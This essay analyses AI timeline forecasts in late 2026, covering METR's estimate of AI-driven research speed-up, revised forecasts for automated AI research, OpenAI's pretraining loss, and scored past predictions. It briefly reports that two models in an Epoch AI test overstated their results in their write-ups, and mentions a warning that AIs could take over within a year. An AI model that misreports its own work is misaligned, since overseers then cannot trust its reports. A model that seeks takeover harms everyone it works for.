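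Better software requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally and the pace of software progress grows with the square root of their product. If computing power stays on trend, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She roughly estimated that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff had put the figure at about twelve in informal polls.

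Cotra said that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year." She did not present this as her median forecast, but she did call the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

### How the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues published new forecasts five days after METR's assessment. They took it to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had run their model with each forecaster's own inputs, and even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

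| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

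The last method keeps the model unchanged but discards every run that doesn't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs usually have AI with better research taste already, and they include the effect of further automation, so they reach SAR very soon. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the runs that match only the November figure.

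All the forecasters now expected SAR to arrive during 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo moved his SAR date about a year earlier. Lifland moved his much further, since in August his median for the Automated Coder alone was January 2030.

Keeping only the matching runs treats the 1.7 as correct, but a result that seemed so unlikely should also raise doubts about the measurement. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.7. She thinks METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, her probability should rise to 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%, so she should still think METR has probably overestimated. If she had started at 40%, she would now be at 84%. Two people who trust METR equally can therefore reasonably reach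 very different conclusions, and much depends on whether 4% was a sensible starting estimate.

Most of the methods also depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself, so an error in either would affect several dates at once. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they described their analysis of why the old model had failed as highly preliminary.

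### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, had long argued that AI would transform the world gradually. In 2023 he gave a 40% chance that by 2040 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. In November 2026 he gave three days of talks and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks that very rapid progress is close and that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. That range is a warning about how soon a takeover could happen, not a median estimate of when AI will reach a particular capability.

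In June 2025, Patel argued that it was hard to get ordinary human labour out of language models because they didn't learn on the job. His median date for AI that could learn on the job as easily as an office worker was 2032. He now expects superintelligence, a much more demanding milestone, by 2030.

METR's report prompted many of that month's revisions, so the agreement among them adds little to the evidence in the report.

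### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

OpenAI soon provided evidence of a different kind. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

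On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. Pachocki wanted developers to use the measure in shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

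The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but acknowledged that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into pieces.

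gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI solved its problems then and applied all the improvements that its researchers had been saving up, the loss would fall steeply until it had caught up. This fits the timing of the bend very well. It also gives a prediction, because catching up has to end, while acceleration caused by AI should continue.

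Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but noted that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Broad measures of capability also don't show the bend in OpenAI's data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the hypothesis METR offered for this gap the next day, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The loss record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but much weaker evidence about why it improved or when SAR will arrive.

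### Does faster AI research lead to general ability?

Two weeks after writing an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind about what followed from them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) begins with the gap between SAR and TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats closing this gap as more AI research, so evidence that research is speeding up moves both predicted dates earlier. But people who expect general machine intelligence much later often think that closing the gap depends on something outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. An AI might be superb at designing training runs and still need years of records from hospitals or courtrooms before it could match the best doctors and lawyers.

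METR measured nothing that bears on how long TED-AI would take to follow SAR. Someone who thought in October that SAR would come soon and TED-AI fifteen years later should move both dates earlier, but METR's report gives her no reason to change the gap between them. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck between the two plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

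Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They could accept METR's estimate in full, because it covers only well-specified tasks. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. That could be true even if SAR arrives in 2027, so it isn't a rival date for SAR.

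### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Tadepalli also questions the 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, according to a model of Greenblatt's. Tadepalli thinks such growth is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power.

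A factor of 1.24 would still leave most of METR's estimate unexplained, since 1.9 ÷ 1.24 is about 1.5. The result also depends partly on what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused some of that growth too. But computing power costs money and takes time to install, so a speed-up that relies on it can't compound as easily as one from software alone.

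Tadepalli next objects that the claimed effect on researchers is too large to believe. He considers a sevenfold speed-up, less than Cotra's tenfold one. Adding staff helps much less than making each person faster. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a company would need 49 times as many people to match a sevenfold speed-up, so it should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. Cotra's figure raises that to 99%. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject such statements.

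OpenAI did ask its researchers something similar. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster.

That answer probably understates the total, because the question excludes the contribution of GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant. Tadepalli himself expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. METR treated Anthropic's polls, in which staff replied with emojis, as very loose evidence, and Cotra's tenfold figure comes mainly from METR's overall estimate. Doubting the polls therefore doesn't refute her calculation, but it removes the main public check on it. If researchers can't believe what a tenfold speed-up implies, either the model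 that connects labour to progress is wrong, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

Google DeepMind's recovery is harder to interpret. Many people, including Tadepalli, had assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead because they had better AI to help with their research. In late 2026, however, Google's new Gemini models roughly matched theirs on public benchmarks. Tadepalli sees this as evidence that help from AI isn't yet decisive. But Google has a great deal of computing power, and nobody outside the companies can compare their unreleased models.

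### Can AI invent, and will progress get harder?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the ability that SAR needs most. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had never seen. Each ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol's method gave 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's gave 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

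This is consistent with METR's findings. AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the important ideas, and METR found that AI could not yet make the most significant contributions alone. But the test is evidence against SAR being very close, since a company that relied entirely on AI would need AI to supply those ideas. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Both already had information about the human method, so the result can't show how much better they had become at inventing.

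The argument about diminishing returns concerns what happens after AI takes over the research. Ramez Naam had argued earlier that each gain in intelligence may be harder to achieve than the last. He returned to the subject six weeks before METR's report, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He concluded that such an explosion is not imminent, according to the summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). Cotra's calculation also includes diminishing returns, which is why her figure for labour rose from between four and nine to about ten.

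In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers how far the new evidence answers this argument. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him think that better AI supplies much more labour than he had believed. They also suggest slightly better returns to research effort than he had assumed.

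Davidson changed his mind least about whether extra labour helps much when computing power for experiments is limited. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that labour is almost useless without it. But a limit that appears only when research is several times faster than today would not have shown up yet. Some improvements may also work only in larger models than anyone has trained. He therefore moved strongly towards an early date for automated AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards, which he thinks still may or may not happen.

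### Why so many people moved at once

Mowshowitz attributes the sharp change to many people correcting an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. In September, Anthropic estimated in its documentation for Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was a factor of at least 1.5, while Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. METR then estimated a factor of about two. This was a small change for anyone who had believed Anthropic, but people who had discounted its claims as marketing had to make the whole adjustment in a week.

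It was reasonable to discount those claims, because a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to impress investors. METR took no payment, and people trusted its estimate because it came from outsiders who had seen the data. So experts revised their dates partly because they now had a source they believed.

Tadepalli suspects that people respond more readily to evidence for early dates than to evidence against them. A simple test is whether someone would have lowered her estimate after an unremarkable report. Suppose that before the report she gave SAR a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and thought there was a 25% chance that METR would find a large acceleration. If such a finding would raise her probability to 50%, then an unremarkable report should have lowered it to 10%, since 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. If she would have stayed at 20% after an unremarkable report, she was not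 weighing the evidence evenly.

Mowshowitz agrees that some people went too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

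## How accurate have the forecasts been?

It is too early to check the new dates for 2027, but many older forecasts can now be checked. The most striking miss was in mathematics, where an achievement researchers expected to take about thirty years took less than two.

### A famous problem in 21 months

The forecast comes from AI Impacts' repeated survey. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to estimate when an AI given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". People had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems. The combined answer was 27 years. According to Todd, the median answer in December 2024 was about 2054.

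*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 8 September 2026, presents a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about ninety years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. An OpenAI model proved that it can. A smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that spins faster and faster as its core shrinks, until some quantity in the equations becomes infinite. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

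The result surprised OpenAI too. A week earlier, the company had given the model all six open Millennium problems, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any." Up to 10,000 AI agents worked at once for about 88 hours.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but "not without controversy". Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their sessions had helped improve its models. If that data did help, the model had a little more human input than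 the survey question allows.

The dispute makes little difference to the date, because a second famous problem was solved within weeks. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem in 2012 as an example of an insight whose arrival nobody could date. Because Alpöge worked on it with the AI, it fits the survey's wording less well than Navier–Stokes does.

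A median forecast of 2054 doesn't rule out general machine intelligence arriving in 2026. Suppose a respondent in December 2024 thought the chance of its arrival was the same every year. A 50% chance by 2054 then works out to about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so one early arrival can't show that she reasoned badly.

But other groups also gave low probabilities, some of them on an easier question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports 60% by 2040. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave 7% by December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few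 people who predicted the result, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The panel's apparent accuracy depends on which deadline one scores. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The median expert's forecast of a single event gets three different scores: 0.81 for 10% by 2027, 0.64 for 20% by 2030, and 0.16 for 60% by 2040.

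The forecasts also got the order of events wrong, which is harder to excuse than wrong dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, write a good machine-learning paper in 19, prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22, and solve a famous problem in 27. AI has already solved a famous problem, but robots still can't wire a house. Too much caution about the overall pace of progress wouldn't explain this mistake.

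### Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue

AI got very good at difficult problems with known answers before it solved open ones. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of such problems. According to Aigazine, 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to have solved the benchmark by 2030. By September 2026, the best score was 94%. That month, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, up from a best of about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025.

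In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from several groups, including his own as a member of the panel, with what had happened:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
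| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

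Every forecast in the table erred in the same direction. For work tasks, the panel forecast almost no change from the level when it answered, which Aigazine gives as 4.1%. The time-horizon result is the least certain, because METR had only a few tasks long enough to test the newest models properly. Todd's own forecast of a six-hour horizon by the end of 2026 still seemed on track in October. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may have been too optimistic.

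Todd gives two reasons for his slow forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated how low scores grow. Suppose a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who adds two points a year expects 10% three years later, while someone who doubles it each year expects 32%. (The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%, but a forecaster who starts at 4% has a long way to go before that matters.)

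In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

In the XPT forecasting tournament, too, experts did better than superforecasters on AI. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the questions that came due by mid-2025. Four concerned AI, three of them about benchmarks and one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. On average, AI experts had given about a 25% chance of progress as fast as what occurred, and superforecasters about 10%. For the gold medal, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Google DeepMind's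 Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035. Across all the tournament's subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Some forecasters did expect fast progress on a benchmark. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, begun in December 2024, about RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has also timed human experts. They expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance within the year. By May, OpenAI's small model o4-mini had passed the median expert when given 32 hours in total. But they were forecasting only a year ahead, and OpenAI announced strong results for o3 while some of them were still answering.

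### How close was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* seemed extreme to many readers when it appeared in April 2025. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues, two of whom had helped to write it, judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, events had covered between eleven and a half and fifteen months of the scenario in sixteen and a half months, and were two to five months behind. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue figure was too low, by a factor of about 1.7.

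This is impressive, but the forecasters graded their own scenario. More importantly, only its ordinary predictions have come due so far. A reader who expected steady progress, with no leap to superintelligence in 2027, could have accepted most of what the scenario described up to the summer of 2026. The forecasters' model also did not predict the speed-up that METR estimated in November.

### Forecasts that were too early

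In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would be better at their work. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software can now read some kinds of scan very well. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order, and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so a program that does one part of the job may help them read more scans rather than replace them.

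Forecasts for driverless cars failed at about the same time. General Motors missed its planned 2019 launch of a driverless taxi service. That year Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla's first paid service, a small one, opened in 2025 with an employee in each car. Other companies' driverless taxis now carry passengers, but only in some cities.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is the front page of AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that logs the "loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and found one correct, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were Hinton's forecast, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

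Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The word "may" makes his forecast hard to score as right or wrong. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That didn't happen, but Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that his own company had passed that level by September 2026. His prediction therefore came true there about eighteen months after he made it, which is at the slow end of Todd's rule. Anthropic builds AI for programmers, and most other employers have further to go.

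### Jobs and economic growth

Most of the forecasters Todd compares correctly expected that AI would not have a large effect on output or employment by now. He had agreed, writing that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

His agreement shows why this success is weak evidence about general machine intelligence. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both have correctly predicted an ordinary economy in 2026. The XPT forecasts have the same problem. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, and the median expert gave 19%. Output has grown by about 3% a year since then, as both would have expected.

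The revenue figures are compatible with the lack of a clear rise in economic growth. A hundred billion dollars a year is about a third of one percent of American output, so AI companies can beat every revenue forecast by a wide margin and still barely show up in national statistics.

### Why measurable tasks came early

Proofs and benchmark answers are easy to check, so a developer can train a model on thousands of similar problems and automatically reward each correct answer. A model searching for a proof also needs to succeed only once. If only one of OpenAI's 10,000 agents had found the argument, Lean would still have confirmed it and the problem would have been solved.

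A self-driving taxi has to succeed on nearly every trip. A model that answers 94% of FrontierMath correctly sets a record, but nobody would license a car that crashed on 6% of its trips. The last few percent may take longer than all the rest, and they depend on rare events that are hard to collect or simulate. Deployment then depends on insurers, regulators, buyers and the people whose jobs would change, none of whom an AI company controls.

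Todd had expected a similar gap within mathematics. He gave 7% partly because he thought AI might do well on difficult problems with known answers and still lack new ideas. The gap turned out to be short, at least where a computer can check the result. Forecasters still disagree, mostly about whether it will be as short for work that a computer can't check, such as choosing a research programme or running a hospital.

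### Choosing what to score

Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI, while the Ledger's record suggests that four out of five predictions exaggerate it. Both can be right, because they scored different people on different questions. The Ledger collects claims that attract attention, and predictions that AI will not do something this year rarely attract any. Five cases is also a very small sample. Forecasters who were right half the time would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time.

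Deadlines also distort the record, though less obviously. As with the predictions made before 2012, the most optimistic forecasts fail first because their dates come first. For long forecasts, the bias runs the other way. A median date of 2054 can look much too late in any year before then, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2054. So of the long forecasts that people can already judge by events, nearly all that look wrong will have been too slow.

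Even a perfect forecaster can seem wrong if people only look at the milestones that arrived. Suppose she gives each of twenty milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and two of them do, as she should expect. An article about those two would report that she had thought each one very unlikely. Readers would need to see the other eighteen to know that she was right. The LEAP panel answers a fixed set of questions with fixed deadlines, so researchers can score all of them, including the less interesting ones.

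This doesn't vindicate the panel's forecasts for AI capabilities, which missed often and nearly always in the same direction. But the misses aren't independent, and three of them may reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress. If AI improved twice as fast as forecasters expected, their forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon would all be wrong.

### Does a good record make an AGI date more credible?

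Short-range questions mostly test a forecaster's view of the pace of progress, but a date for AGI also depends on how much work remains. Suppose that at the start of 2025 one person thought ten years of work remained at the pace of 2024, and another thought thirty. AI then improves twice as fast as both had assumed. If that pace lasts, the first should expect AGI about five years after the start of 2025, and the second about fifteen. Benchmark results would show that both had underestimated the pace, but not which of them was right about the remaining work.

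Given the proofs in mathematics, forecasters who thought that original mathematics needed an idea nobody had yet found should now believe that less work remains. Those whose doubts were always about robots or on-the-job learning have much less reason to change their minds.

The superforecasters' skill at predicting world events also didn't make them as good as AI experts at predicting AI benchmarks three years ahead. Skill at predicting benchmarks may likewise not carry over to predicting general machine intelligence, which could be decades away.

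The two groups' dates show how little a track record helps. Hadshar reports that in 2022 the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI, able among other things to pass a two-hour Turing test, in 2060, while the median expert expected it in 2046. The experts had the better record on AI, so anyone choosing by track record would have taken the earlier date. By spring 2026 the LEAP panel's superforecasters put AGI at 2047 and its experts at 2050, so anyone using the same rule would now take the later date.

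## What can a shorter timeline tell us about the importance of earlier results?

If someone moves her date for AGI from the 2050s to the 2030s because she thinks less work remains, she may also conclude that earlier research brought the field much closer to AGI than anyone realised. That conclusion doesn't follow if she moved the date because the work is going faster. Unless a source is given, the probabilities and amounts of work in the AI examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

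### Less work left, or faster work

Suppose a result contributed one unit of the work needed for general machine intelligence, and thirty units seemed to remain at the time. Its share of the total was 1 in 31, or about 3%. At one unit a year, the remaining work would take thirty years, and forecasters have now cut that estimate to three.

If they cut it because only three units remain, the result's share was really 1 in 4. Nothing about the result has changed, but it covered a quarter of the distance and not a thirtieth. If thirty units still remain and researchers now do ten a year, the wait is also three years, but the result's share is still 1 in 31. The credit for the shorter wait then goes to whatever raised the pace, such as more money, better chips or AI that does research. There are also mixtures of the two:

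| Units remaining | Units a year | Wait | Share of the earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 years | 3% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 years | 25% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 years | 14% |
| 15 | 5 | 3 years | 6% |
| 30 | 10 | 3 years | 3% |

The last four rows all give the same date, so the date alone can't tell anyone how important the result was.

Importance can also mean how much later the milestone would come if nobody had found the result. At the old pace of one unit a year, researchers would need an extra year to do the missing unit, but at ten units a year they would need about five weeks. By this measure, a faster pace makes most old results less important, because researchers could now replace them more quickly. The exception is a result that raised the pace, since researchers would have to find it at the old pace, delaying the milestone by a full year.

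A smaller estimate of the remaining work doesn't make every earlier result more important. Suppose most of the thirty units consisted of writing down common sense as explicit rules, and machines turn out to learn it from text. The results behind the learning method now make up a larger share of the total work, but earlier work on writing the rules has lost most of its value for building general machine intelligence.

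### Does an early date mean that existing methods are enough?

Another reason to credit old results is that a short wait for AGI leaves new methods little time to mature. Backpropagation, for example, was widely known for 26 years before it clearly beat other methods at recognising photographs. If new methods usually take that long, an AGI that arrives within five years will almost certainly rely on existing methods.

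Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that existing methods are enough. If they are, she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and if they aren't, only 2%. Her overall chance of arrival is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 2%, or 16.4%. If AGI does arrive in that time, Bayes' rule gives

P(existing methods were enough) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.150 / 0.164 ≈ 91%

If it doesn't arrive, her 30% should fall to 0.150 / (0.150 + 0.686), or about 18%.

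Nobody in 2026 has seen AGI arrive, though. The most that anyone has is a forecast. Suppose some news persuades her to raise her chance of arrival from 16.4% to 50%, and tells her nothing else about methods. She should then average the two answers:

0.5 × 91% + 0.5 × 18% ≈ 55%

That is well above 30% but well below 91%. People who talk about a forecast as if the event had already happened skip this step.

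The calculation also depends on the kind of news. She gets 55% by multiplying the odds of arrival by the same factor whether or not new methods are necessary. This raises her chance of arrival from 50% to 84% if existing methods are enough, and from 2% to 9% if they aren't. News that research is going faster should probably raise the 2% to more than 9%, since faster research helps people find new methods. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to it.

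Suppose she raises the 2% to 20% for this reason. An actual arrival would then raise her 30% only to 52% (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.14)), and a 50% forecast would raise it to about 36%. So if the date moved because the pace rose, the argument for existing methods becomes much weaker.

Recent history also suggests that new methods can spread much faster than backpropagation did. Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, which the company released about eleven months later. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Whether this was a new method is debatable, because reinforcement learning is decades old but its large-scale use to make language models reason was new. A forecaster who counts it as an existing method will find it easier to believe that existing methods are enough, so forecasters should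 decide what counts as new before they look at the answer.

### Learning about the past from later data

An event in 2026 can change an estimate of where research stood in 2020. Statisticians routinely do this when they estimate an earlier state from data collected both before and after it, a method called smoothing.

Suppose a navigator estimates at noon that her ship is 40 km from port, with a standard error of 10 km. The ship then sails about 20 km towards port, a distance she knows with a standard error of 5 km. At two o'clock a landmark shows her that the port is 12 km away. The ship must therefore have been about 32 km away at noon, with an error of 5 km. She weights each estimate by one over its squared error:

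(40/10² + 32/5²) / (1/10² + 1/5²) = 33.6 km

If she had known the distance sailed only to within 20 km, the same formula would give 38.4 km, and the landmark would hardly have changed her noon estimate. Similarly, unless forecasters know how fast research has progressed since 2020, they can learn little about how far it had got by 2020, even from an accurate picture of 2026.

OpenAI's pretraining record is a real example. If gw is right that the steep fall in loss in 2026 came from improvements saved up over two years, an observer who thought in 2025 that this research had stalled should now rate the work of those two years more highly. She has no reason to change her view if the fall came instead from AI speeding up the research in 2026.

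Smoothing assumes that the statistician had the right possibilities in mind from the beginning. Often someone thinks of a hypothesis only after the data are in, and this creates a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein found that general relativity explains the difference, and physicists count this as strong evidence for the theory. But Bayes' rule says that

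P(theory | orbit) = P(orbit | theory) × P(theory) / P(orbit)

Everybody was already certain about the orbit, so P(orbit) and P(orbit | theory) were both 1, and conditioning on the orbit doesn't change the probability of the theory. By this calculation, a fact that people already know can never support a new theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

The philosopher Daniel Garber replied that Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory implied the orbit, and that learning this logical fact could raise the theory's probability even though the orbit was already known. Colin Howson argues that replies of this kind cannot work, and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning already has a straightforward answer.

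Demski's *Problem of Old Evidence* describes a common Bayesian approach, which is to pretend that every hypothesis was there from the beginning. Suppose a physicist would have given general relativity a 10% chance before anyone measured Mercury's orbit. The theory makes the observed shift in the orbit certain, and its rivals together make it 5% likely. The observation then raises her probability for the theory to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.045), or 69%. However, it is hard to say honestly what she would have thought without the measurement. If someone had built the theory to fit Mercury's orbit, the fit would be much less impressive.

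The same approach works for AI. Someone who only recently took seriously the idea that little work remains can go back through the old results and ask how likely each one was if that idea is true, and how likely it was if a rival idea is true instead. She has to include the disappointments in this old evidence, such as the fact that robots still can't wire a house.

### Fermi's uranium experiments

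A later discovery in physics famously changed the meaning of old results. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons. In many of them, the nucleus absorbed a neutron, which then turned into a proton and produced the next element in the periodic table. Uranium, element 92, was the heaviest known element, so Fermi hoped that bombarding it would make element 93 and perhaps 94.

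Fermi's group found more than four half-lives, though one or two new elements should have produced only one or two, as Pearson (2015) recounts in *On the belated discovery of fission*. Fermi showed that the substance with a 13-minute half-life was not any element from 86 to 92. Physicists firmly believed that a neutron could knock nothing heavier than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus, so they ruled out anything much lighter. Fermi concluded that he had made something heavier than uranium, and almost everyone agreed.

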